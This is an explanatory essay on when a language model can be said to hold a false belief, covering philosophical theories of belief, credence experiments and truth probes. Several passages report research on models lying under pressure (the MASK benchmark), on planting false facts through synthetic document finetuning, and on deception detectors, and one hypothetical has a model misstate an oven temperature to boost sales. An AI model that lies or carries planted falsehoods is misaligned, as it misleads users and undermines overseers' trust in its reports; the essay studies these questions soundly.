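# When is it accurate to say that an AI system holds a false belief?

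## What is claimed when a model is said to believe something false

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, users, journalists and researchers often explain it by saying that the model "believes" something false. This claims much more than they observed, which is a false sentence on a screen. It attributes to the program a state that probably existed before the question was asked and will continue to affect what the program does. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a program can be in such a state, and even those who think it can would not use it to explain every wrong answer.

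### How a language model produces text

A language model is an artificial neural network, made up of layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. In the standard account, given in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), the network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer transforms these lists, mixing into each one information from other tokens in the text. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. The network then outputs, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next given all the tokens before it, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). In an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), the text so far is "New Orleans is in", and a good model gives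 "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one.

Training sets the weights. Developers run the network over text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next would get a slightly higher probability. Nobody writes "cakes bake at 350°F" into the program. If the finished model gives that figure, it is because recipes in the training text included it and the adjustments made "350" likely after a question about cake.

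The software writes by drawing one token from the probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again. The text the model is given at each step is its context, which includes any instructions from the company running the chatbot, the user's question, earlier turns and whatever the model has written so far. Because each token is drawn at random according to the probabilities, the same question can get different answers on different runs. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it some yes-or-no questions, gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, because it never chose one at the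 start. A model that wrote its choice down in a hidden monologue could stick to it, and many newer models do write a "reasoning trace" before they reply. A fluent and consistent answer is therefore weak evidence that the model had settled on anything before giving it.

After this first stage, a network continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Developers therefore train it further, on sample conversations and then on human rankings of alternative answers, to make its replies helpful, honest and harmless. Herrmann and Levinstein are more critical, saying that models get better at "telling users what they want to hear".

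Being trained to predict tokens does not rule out having beliefs. Millière and Buckner call the inference that it does the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Herrmann and Levinstein draw a comparison with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and, as a by-product, produced creatures that track the truth at least some of the time. Tracking the truth might also help a model predict text. Whether models have beliefs remains open, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have nothing that deserves to be called belief.

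### Belief, credence and the false statement

Philosophers use "belief" in a less demanding sense than most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case. This need not involve conviction, doubt, or conscious thought; most people believe that they have heads but seldom think about it. What one believes is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are two sentences that express the same proposition. People can also hope that a proposition is true or doubt it, but a belief is mistaken whenever its proposition is false. Someone who believes that cakes bake at 450°F is mistaken, while someone who only wishes that they did is not.

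Beliefs also help explain and predict what people do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. If she had only sung the words "there's beer in the fridge", nobody could have predicted the walk.

Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which run from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A model's output probabilities measure how likely each token, or piece of text, is to come next. A probability of 0.6 on the token "450" is therefore not the same as a credence of 0.6 that cakes bake at 450°F. That probability would drop sharply if the question asked for Celsius, though the proposition would be the same. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that this difference defeats attempts to derive credences from token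 probabilities.

A person who does not believe a proposition may think it false, may have considered it and suspended judgment, or may never have formed a view. The last two are kinds of ignorance, not false belief. For example, someone who has never baked may guess 450 when pressed for an oven temperature, without believing that 450 is correct.

When someone lies or pretends, what they say differs from what they believe. According to the traditional definition set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends the other person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery,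 so the prisoner has lied even though his statement is true. A person who passes on a falsehood in good faith is wrong but is not lying. An actor who speaks a false line is neither wrong nor lying, because he does not believe the line and does not intend the audience to believe it.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured false beliefs separately from lies. They asked models about a fact several times in neutral terms and counted a consistent answer as the model's belief; where the answers conflicted, they recorded "no belief". They also raised the same fact in situations that gave the model some reason to misstate it. They counted a belief that contradicted the facts as an inaccuracy, and a statement under pressure that contradicted the belief as a lie. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank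 correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues designed the scenarios to create an intent to mislead but did not check that the models had it, so "lie" may be too strong for some of what they counted. Even so, the opposite trends in accuracy and honesty are hard to explain if models' false statements simply express false beliefs.

### One answer, five origins

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how hot the oven should be for a cake, and it answers 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The example comes from *Believe It or Not*, in which Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted this and other false facts in models to test how deeply the models absorbed them. A chatbot could come to give this answer in at least five different ways.

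- (a) Someone trained the model further on a large number of generated documents, textbooks and news articles among them, that all treat 450°F as normal. The method is known as synthetic document finetuning. The error now sits in the weights and goes with the model into every conversation.
- (b) The weights are those of an ordinary model, but its instructions state that cakes bake at 450°F. The error sits in the context, and a conversation without those instructions would lack it.
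- (c) Neither the weights nor the context settle the matter, and the draw happened to come out at 450. Another run might give 375. (With something as well documented as cake this would take a rather poor model. With an obscure regional pastry it could happen to a good one.)
- (d) The user asked the model to play a hopeless but confident television chef, and this is the chef's advice.
- (e) The model gives 350°F when nothing hangs on the answer, but here it gives the wrong figure so that the user will accept it. A firm that sells very hot ovens might have ended up with such a model by rewarding it for sales.

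The sentence is the same in all five cases, so nobody could tell the histories apart from the sentence alone. The strongest candidate for "it believes this" is (a), where the model is much like a person who grew up with bad cookbooks. In (c), (d) and (e), we would ordinarily say instead that the model guessed, was acting, and lied, respectively. Case (b) is hard to say, because the model might be treating the instruction as news about the world or as a request to play along. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, suspect that both happen, and that which one happens depends partly on how plausible the instruction is. Even (d) needed checking. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether a model that takes on a historical character, and asserts what people of that era believed,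 changes internally along with its speech. When they used instructions alone to set up the character, the model changed very little internally.

Shanahan and colleagues would not use the word "believes" for any of the five. In their view, a chatbot is playing a part even when it answers sincerely, and nothing behind the part has opinions of its own. They imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and which names France, the 2018 winners, as champions. They argue that the model does not literally believe this but is playing a well-informed person of 2018, who would believe it. On that view, (a) is a special case of (d). They were writing mainly about models that had not yet been trained to be helpful, and they say it is unclear how well their account applies after that training. If a model plays a part in every conversation and never drops it, the part may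 also be hard to distinguish from a belief.

Replacing the word "belief" with another term doesn't settle the dispute. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a comic sketch by Jessica on a statistics blog, a speaker switches from "beliefs" to "subjective distributions", then to "belief-like representation" and eventually to "vectors", and the audience objects every time. It helps more to say what a belief requires, and philosophers had three answers to that long before chatbots existed. According to interpretationism, a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F if attributing that belief to it, within a rational pattern of beliefs and aims, explains and predicts its behaviour well enough. According to representationalism, the model believes this if it has an internal state that carries that content and plays the role of a belief in its processing. According to dispositionalism, it believes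 this if it is disposed to act and react as a believer would across many situations.

### What depends on the answer

Calling the model in (e) deceptive means claiming that it believes the right figure, or at least that it disbelieves the one it gave. So anyone who holds that models have no beliefs must reject both "it believes this" and "it lied to me", at least as literal descriptions. Smith and colleagues explain how this affects people who build deception detectors, which are tools meant to flag when a model is trying to mislead. Testing a detector requires examples labelled honest or deceptive, and each label depends on a claim about what the model believed. If a tester labels (a) deceptive, a detector that correctly does not flag it will be marked wrong.

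The answer also affects what we should expect the model to do next. If the model in (a) believes the figure, the error should appear even when nobody has mentioned cake temperatures, such as in code for a smart oven or safety rules for a commercial bakery. Case (c) gives no reason to expect this. The model in (d) should stop playing the chef when the scene ends, and the model in (e) should give the right figure to a customer who has already bought an oven.

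The cases also differ in how the error can be corrected. In (b), someone can delete a line from the instructions. In (c), a reliable recipe in the context would probably fix the problem, as would permission to answer "I don't know". In (a), correcting the model during one conversation doesn't affect the next, because the error is in the weights, and a lasting fix may take more training. Case (d) needs no correction unless someone mistakes the chef for an adviser. In (e), supplying the right temperature wouldn't help, because the model already has it. Someone would have to change whatever rewarded giving the wrong one.

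## Whether the belief predicts what the model does (interpretationism)

People predict what someone will do by working out what that person believes and wants, and then assuming that the person will act sensibly on it. They can do this without knowing anything about the person's brain. Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour can be predicted in this way. If they are right, we can find out whether a chatbot believes that cakes bake at 450°F by attributing the belief to it and checking whether this makes the rest of its behaviour easier to predict.

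### Dennett, Davidson and Lewis

The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this method the intentional stance, in work that began with "Intentional Systems" (1971). His example was a chess computer. Its next move could in principle be predicted from its circuits or its program, but nobody can do that during a game. A player who assumes the machine knows the rules and wants to win can rule out most of its legal moves at once. Dennett later argued that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably from this stance, over a wide range of situations, is a believer in the full sense.

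Donald Davidson reached a similar view through the study of language. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), he imagined someone trying, without a dictionary, to understand a speaker of a language she doesn't know. She can observe which sentences he accepts as true, and when. For instance, he accepts "Es regnet" mostly when it is raining nearby. But what he accepts depends both on what the words mean and on what he believes, and she knows neither. Davidson proposed that she assume from the start that the speaker is mostly right, and work out the meanings from there. This assumption is called the principle of charity.

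David Lewis, in a 1974 paper with the same title, gave the interpreter far more evidence. He supposed that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, including his past and the state of his nervous system, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis answered that our interpretation should satisfy several constraints together as well as possible. For example, the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should make sense of what he does and be reasonable given the life he has led.

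Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, applied interpretationism to language models. Roughly, they say that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. Whether an explanation is good doesn't depend on whether someone finds it convincing. An ancient thinker might have explained a falling apple by its desire to fall, but that was still a bad explanation. Similarly, ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, might fool someone for an hour, but a lookup table still explains its replies better than beliefs do, because the table also predicts its blunders.

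Unlike with ELIZA, nobody can use the full explanation of a modern model's behavior, because it would involve the training data and billions of weights. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The model may answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. The short description "It believes that Lu is a French history professor" predicts all of these answers. Lederman and Mahowald apply the same reasoning to invented details. If the model says without any evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, the belief may still be worth attributing if the model later says that Lu's office is in Cambridge. If its further answers about Lu contradict one another, the attribution predicts nothing and the interpretationist should drop it. For the same reason, the interpretationist should not attribute a belief in case (c), the lucky draw,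 where another run would have given 375°F.

### When an interpreter may attribute an error

Someone who looks for the beliefs that would make a system rational and mostly right will be slow to attribute false ones. Davidson thought this was right, up to a point. He described two friends watching a ketch sail past, one of whom admires the "yawl". Ketches and yawls differ in where the small rear mast stands, so the friend may have misjudged its position. But if he had a clear view, he more probably uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch, in which case he has made no mistake about the boat.

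The same doubt can arise about a chatbot that gives 450°F for a cake. If it also puts the boiling point of water at 312°F and a healthy body temperature at 199°F, its "°F" is probably a scale that reads 100 degrees higher than ours, and its 450°F is our 350°F, a normal temperature for baking a cake. The chatbot can be wrong about cakes only if it is right about many related things, such as what an oven is and how hot 450°F is. Davidson concluded that any false belief needs a background of true ones, since otherwise nothing determines what the belief is about. He even questioned how clear it is that some ancient people believed the earth was flat, given how few true beliefs they had about this planet.

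Under Davidson's principle, an interpreter should aim for agreement but allow for errors she can explain. The model in case (a) easily qualifies as holding a false belief by this standard. It talks about ovens, flour and Fahrenheit like everyone else and differs on one figure, because its developers trained it further on documents with the wrong temperature.

Lewis's version of charity allows for more error. We should attribute to Karl the beliefs we would have had in his place, including any mistakes his evidence would have led us to make. Someone whose cookbooks all said 450°F would believe 450°F. On this view, the *true* belief in case (a) would need special explanation.

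The two versions give different results when a model makes many errors. A model trained only on books from before 1500 might say that the sun orbits the earth and recommend bloodletting for a fever. By Davidson's principle, each disagreement with us counts somewhat against interpreting the model as believing these things, though less if we can explain the disagreement. By Lewis's, the model would be much more puzzling if it agreed with Copernicus, whose work it had never read. Lewis's version suits language models better, because a developer can look up what a model has read, and nobody can do that for a person. But training text is only loosely like evidence, because it includes novels, jokes and lies, and training rewards a model for continuing those accurately too.

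Lewis's principle also applies to details a model invents. If we had no evidence about where Lu teaches, we would form no view, so by default we attribute no view to the model either. Only a consistent pattern in what the model goes on to say and do can outweigh that default.

### Whether a believer must understand that it could be wrong

Davidson set one further condition, which would rule out many candidates before anyone checked whether attributing beliefs to them predicted their behavior. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) he argued that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it could be mistaken, which requires grasping the difference between true and false belief. He later used surprise as an example. Someone who believes he has a coin in his pocket and then finds the pocket empty is surprised, in Davidson's sense, only if he is aware that he believed one thing and the truth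 is another. A dog may keep barking at an oak after the cat has slipped into a maple, but Davidson saw no such awareness in the dog and would not grant that it believed the cat was in the oak.

Language models can explain what a false belief is, and they apologise for mistakes, often when they have not made one. This is weak evidence, because their training text is full of people doing both. It is more informative to check whether a model behaves differently when it is more likely to be wrong.

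Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, ran an experiment that comes close to this. They asked seven models questions from four datasets, measured each model's confidence in its answer, told it the answer was incorrect, and recorded whether it kept the answer. A score of +1 meant that the model was always more likely to keep a confident answer than a doubtful one, and −1 meant the reverse. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and the smaller GPT-4o mini 0.88, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, scored 0.44. All seven kept correct answers more often than incorrect ones. On short factual questions, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when Pal and colleagues read its confidence from token probabilities, but +0.64 when they estimated confidence by asking repeatedly.

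These models were somewhat sensitive to their own errors, though the sensitivity was patchy and depended on how it was measured. Davidson would not have accepted this as a grasp of error, since a device can respond to its own unreliability without any concept of truth. But his condition looks too strong. A toddler who goes to the cupboard for a biscuit seems to believe that the biscuits are there, long before she can say what a mistaken belief is, and Dennett attributed beliefs to animals. If the toddler counts as a believer, failing Davidson's condition doesn't by itself show that a model lacks beliefs.

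### Sixteen prompts and one number

According to Goldstein and Lederman's "What Does ChatGPT Want?" (2025), a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. They give no figure for how good the predictions must be. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) started from this condition and measured how good the predictions are. They considered only yes-or-no questions whose answers are uncertain, where the prediction can be exact. If a model has a degree of belief about whether a certain patient has kidney disease, one number should account for everything it says and does about that disease in that patient.

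They took 500 cases from each of three domains. The first was screening for chronic kidney disease, using patient profiles from a US national health survey. In the second, the model read transcripts, from one player's point of view, of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, the model read the materials of a social science experiment and forecast which of two conditions would give the higher average result.

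Each case came with 16 prompts. Three were questions about how likely the event was, one to be answered with a number from 0 to 1, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one by choosing among five ranges. The other 13 called for a decision. One was a plain question about whether to screen the patient or, in the other kind of case, vote the player out. Four gave a threshold, such as screening if the probability is at least 10%. Four offered a bet, and four stated how much worse it would be to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one. The thresholds, bets and stated harms matched, so anyone who simply maximised the expected payoff would make the same decisions in all three versions.

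Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which each case has one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, that stands for the language model's credence. For each decision prompt, z fixes the chance that the language model takes the action:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

Here a = 1 means taking the action (screening the patient, accepting the bet), and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). Each decision prompt has its own α and β. The slope β must be positive so that a higher credence makes the action more likely, and a larger β makes the change from refusing to accepting more abrupt. The model's effective threshold is the point where the chance of acting is one half, which occurs when logit(z) = −α/β. For the prompt that asks for a number, the expected answer is z, which puts z on the ordinary probability scale.

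These restrictions are needed because a single real number could encode any behaviour if the rules for decoding it were flexible enough. Smolin and Wilder took the main constraints from Yamin and colleagues' *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). If an agent approximately maximises its expected payoff, its actions should rise with its credence, and the credence should contain all the information about the outcome that the agent acts on.

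After estimating α and β on some cases, they made predictions for new ones. They inferred z from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and z accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models did much worse, though their decisions still tended to rise loosely with z. Adding a second hidden number, or replacing the equation with more flexible curves, gave no detectable improvement.

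A harder version of the test fitted the rule without any examples of one type of decision, such as bets, or of one whole domain, and then used it to predict both. For the strongest models, the rule still accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation. This is stronger evidence than the first result, because there would be no reason to expect an ordinary statistical predictor that didn't use credences to carry over from kidney disease to werewolves.

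Smolin and Wilder also tested how much of this predictive power comes from just asking the model for a probability. For the best models, the answer to "estimate the probability" had over 90% of the predictive power (concordance above chance) of all the other answers together. For weak models, the stated probability was much less predictive. This gives some support to benchmarks like MASK, which treat a model's answers to neutral questions as its beliefs, at least for strong models.

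### What a credence of 0.15 predicts, and when it is mistaken

One of the patient profiles describes a 70-year-old man who reports no high blood pressure, diabetes or heart disease. Suppose a model's credence that he has kidney disease is 0.15. The experimenters offer it bets at odds of r to 1, which gain r points if he has the disease and lose one point if he does not. The expected gain is 0.15r − 0.85, which is positive whenever the credence exceeds 1/(r + 1). A model that maximizes its expected gain will therefore refuse the bets at 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 and accept those at 9 to 1 and 19 to 1.

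Real models are noisier, and the equation can represent that noise. This example compares two invented slopes, a steep one of 3 and a shallow one of 0.3, with α chosen so that the effective threshold is the correct one. At 9 to 1 the threshold is 10%, whose logit is −2.20, so α is 6.59 with the steep slope. The logit of 0.15 is −1.73, so the right-hand side is 6.59 − 5.20 = 1.39, which is an 80% chance of accepting.

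| Odds | Threshold | Expected gain (points) | Chance of accepting, β = 3 | Chance of accepting, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 33.3% | −0.55 | 4% | 42% |
| 4 to 1 | 20% | −0.25 | 26% | 47% |
| 9 to 1 | 10% | +0.50 | 80% | 53% |
| 19 to 1 | 5% | +2.00 | 97% | 59% |

An observer who knows the credence can predict each bet fairly well if the slope is steep, but only slightly better than by tossing a coin if it is shallow, in which case attributing the credence would be of little use. Weaker models also often needed a higher probability before they acted when the prompt described the action as a bet than when it described the same choice as a threshold. The strongest models largely lacked this fault.

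The credence of 0.15 can be correct even if the man does have kidney disease, since about 15 of every 100 patients to whom a model rightly gives 0.15 should turn out to be ill. The credence is mistaken if patients with profiles like his have the disease much more or less often than 15% of the time. If the true rate were 40%, the model would be turning down a 2-to-1 bet worth 0.2 points on average, and leaving unscreened a man who should be screened under a 33.3% threshold. If the true rate were 12%, the model would be slightly wrong but would still make the right choice on all four bets.

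The model's credence should be the one that the evidence in the profile supports, so matching overall frequencies is not enough either. In Smolin and Wilder's test data, 18.2% of the patients had the disease, so a model that answered 0.182 every time would match the overall rate without distinguishing between patients. Lewis's form of charity applies again here. If the medical literature in the training data understated the risk for elderly men, a credence of 0.15 could be mistaken and still be the one we would have reached from the same literature.

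Concordance compares the model's answers only with each other, so a model that estimated every patient's risk at half its true value could score as well as an accurate one. A high score is evidence that the model has a credence, but we need the patients' actual diagnoses to find out whether that credence is accurate.

### Credences that do not fit together

Other researchers have found much less order. Pal and colleagues tested whether models revise their probabilities correctly when they learn more. They gave a model half of a patient's measurements and took its probability of diabetes, P(D). Then they revealed the other half, E, and took the new probability. They also obtained from the model how likely that evidence would be with and without diabetes. Bayes' theorem fixes what the new probability should be, given those other answers:

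P(D | E) = P(E | D)P(D) / [P(E | D)P(D) + P(E | not D)P(not D)]

All seven models gave probabilities far from the ones their own answers implied. The typical gap ranged from about 24 percentage points for Llama to about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the probability after seeing the extra measurements predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the one before.

In a second experiment, the models bet on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model that gives an event 70% when the market gives it 50% should bet that the event will happen. No model bet in the direction of its own stated or measured probability more than 79% of the time in any version, and the GPT models bet against theirs in a majority of cases. Each model mostly chose the same sides when Pal and colleagues changed the payoff rule, so the bets were not random. An interpretationist might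 reply that the bets reveal the model's credence and that its earlier answer was a poor report of it. That could be right, but if an interpretationist may ignore either the answers or the bets whenever they conflict, no such conflict could count against the model having a belief.

Pal and colleagues probably disagree with Smolin and Wilder partly because their methods differed. Pal and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and for the diabetes test they took the probability from a one-letter answer that left no room for reasoning. Smolin and Wilder's prompts told the model to reason first. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models do not update accurately without reasoning. Stronger models give mostly coherent probabilities within a single dialogue, but answers from separate conversations often conflict. Scale also seems to help. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with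 Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues found that larger pre-trained models updated more consistently.

An apparent mismatch between what a model concludes and what it does can also come from careless measurement. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), two models appeared to act against their stated conclusions 26.4% and 22.0% of the time. The software that extracted the conclusions had often mistaken an option the model mentioned and rejected for its conclusion. When the models had to mark their decision with an explicit tag, the figures fell to 0.7% and 1.8%.

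A model can sometimes do better at a task by departing from Bayes' theorem. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence and measured how far each departed from the theorem. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others looked like learned rules of thumb, and the rules of thumb often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities misdescribe the world, so calculating correctly from them gives bad results. This makes it harder to attribute beliefs by assuming rationality, because the more successful behaviour doesn't follow from the probabilities the model states.

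Newer models still give incoherent probabilities. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured this incoherence by the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts of stock returns. For example, if a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5, and will pay $0.60 and $0.50 for the corresponding one-dollar tickets, someone can sell it both for $1.10 and pay out exactly $1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had richer logical connections. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on a different rule, that the probability of an event must equal its average probability across the possible circumstances. The models differed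 about 4.5-fold in how well they followed this rule, and persistent incoherence was a sign that the answer was also wrong.

These results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's. They tested many decisions about one proposition, such as that a patient has kidney disease, whereas the Dutch books concern how the probabilities of different propositions fit together. A model can have a stable credence in each of two propositions even if no rational person would hold both credences at once. People do this too, as Smolin and Wilder point out, and nobody concludes that people lack beliefs. So a chatbot's belief about cakes may predict its next answer about cakes quite well, but predict less well how it will program a smart oven.

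### Whether the view attributes beliefs too cheaply

The most common objection to interpretationism is that it lets almost anything count as having beliefs. Dennett raised this objection himself, using the example of a lectern, whose behaviour one could "predict" by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He replied that this supposition gives us no prediction we didn't already have. A thermostat is a harder case, and Dennett was willing to grant it very simple beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that every viable interpretationist theory attributes beliefs and desires to language agents (systems built around a language model that can plan and act), and that many such theories also attribute them to simpler systems that produce no language. Some readers will take that as a discovery about simple systems, but DeVita's *How Should We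 Interpret Large Language Models?* treats such over-attribution as a reason to reject interpretationism.

Smolin and Wilder's experiment is open to the same complaint. Consider a kidney-risk calculator on a hospital website. It computes one number from the patient's profile, and someone could easily add code that compares the number with whatever threshold, bet or cost the user enters. Its 16 answers would fit the equation better than any language model's, but few people would say that the calculator believes the patient is ill. The language model differs in its breadth, since the calculator can't play Werewolf. We also have no simpler description of the language model to use instead, whereas we have the formula for the calculator. Lederman and Mahowald would dismiss ELIZA on similar grounds.

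Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment suggests that predicting a wide range of behaviour isn't enough either. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of up to, say, an hour, and looks up the next one. It would behave exactly like an intelligent speaker, so the intentional stance would predict it just as well, yet it seems to have no thoughts. Nobody will ever meet such a machine, because its table would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe, but that doesn't defend the principle. *AI Wellbeing* uses William Child's distinction between pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable is enough, and supplemented interpretationism, on which some background condition must also hold. A better answer to Block is to adopt the supplemented version, with a condition on how the system produces its answers. This would exclude his machine,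 but it would also mean that behaviour alone can't settle whether a system has beliefs, and that someone has to examine how it works internally.

Another response is that having beliefs does not require much. Lederman and Mahowald note that on many theories rabbits, spiders and fish have beliefs, and that nothing in interpretationism implies that a believer is conscious. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, instead argues for more care with the word "belief". People say that a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed, which is harmless because nobody then asks the watch to get it right next time, but people do ask this of chatbots. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider the evidence inconclusive on whether models have a full psychology of belief and desire.

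In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers says that a system has a *quasi-belief* that p if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes p. This is the interpretationist's definition of belief without the claim that it describes real belief. An engineer can then say that a model quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux, and predict which commands it will use, without first settling whether programs have minds. Saying that models have quasi-beliefs leaves open whether they also have beliefs, but people can easily mistake it for the claim that models have *only* quasi-beliefs, which is substantial and needs its own argument.

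A quasi-belief still requires consistent behaviour, so a model that gives 450°F on one run and 375°F on the next has neither a belief nor a quasi-belief about the temperature for baking cakes. Chalmers accepts that models will be too inconsistent on some topics to have quasi-beliefs, but he thinks that a large enough core of consistent behaviour remains. He also attributes quasi-beliefs to something narrower than the trained model, a virtual entity that lasts as long as one conversation's memory. On that account, the chatbot in case (b), which has the wrong temperature only in its instructions, might quasi-believe that cakes bake at 450°F until the conversation ends.

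## Whether the belief can be found inside the model (representationalism)

Representationalists hold that a belief is a state inside the believer and that behaviour is only evidence of it. They can therefore explain why Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a table, seems to believe nothing. The machine has no state that represents how hot an oven should be. A language model might have such a state, and researchers can look for it because they can record every number the model computes.

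### What an internal state needs to count as a belief

Jerry Fodor gave this view its best-known form in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and later books. To believe that it is raining, someone must have an internal representation that means it is raining, and that representation must function as a belief. Someone who hopes that it is raining has a representation with the same content, but only the belief would lead her to fetch an umbrella. Fodor also required the representation to cause behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.

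Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a language model's standing beliefs, the kind a person keeps while asleep, would be in its weights, and the beliefs it is using at a given moment would be in its activations. In case (a), where further training put the wrong cake temperature in the weights, researchers would look for that temperature in the activations the model computes when it reads about cakes.

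Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for such a state, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The first is accuracy. A state that researchers think marks sentences as true should mark "Paris is the capital of France" as true. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because they want beliefs to explain why models do so well. They would still use the method to look for false beliefs, but only after establishing it on easy truths. They considered asking only that the beliefs be reasonable given the training data, which is close to Lewis's form of charity, but decided this would be too hard to test.

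The state is coherent if it treats related sentences consistently. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also mark "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as both true or both false.

Uniformity means that one method of reading the state works across subjects, such as the sizes of numbers and the locations of cities. Herrmann and Levinstein require this mainly for practical reasons. A model that tracked truth differently for every subject would in some sense have beliefs, but nobody could find out what it believed about a new subject.

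Finally, the model must use the state when it produces text. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its activations so that the state marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the state.

### How a probe works

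The usual tool for finding such a state is a probe, a small separate classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) ran the model Llama 3.1 8B on 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They recorded its activations at each sentence's final full stop, by which point the model can have combined information from the whole sentence. This gave them 4,096 numbers per sentence at each of the model's 32 layers. For each layer, they trained a probe on the activations and correct labels for 70% of the sentences, then tested it on the activations for the rest. The probe never received the sentences themselves.

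The probe calculates

P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations for one sentence, μ is the average list over the training sentences, and w is a list of numbers that the probe learns. The dot means multiplying w and h − μ entry by entry and adding the results. For example, with two activations, if h − μ were (2, −1) and w were (1, 0.5), the sum would be 1.5 and the probability 0.82. We can picture w as an arrow, and the probe measures how far along it each sentence lies. Researchers call this arrow a truth direction.

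A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from a model's activations, but the model may not use that information. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. Probes could decode from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the activations might have recorded only the moves, with the probe computing the board from them. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations to change the state of one square. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position, so it was using the information the probe had decoded.

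### Two early truth probes

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and reported high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the statements included "Penguins can fly" but nothing like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would give. It fell even when they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. So the probes were not detecting truth, and may instead have been detecting something like how closely "Paris" and "France" are associated, which is the same in "Paris is not in France".

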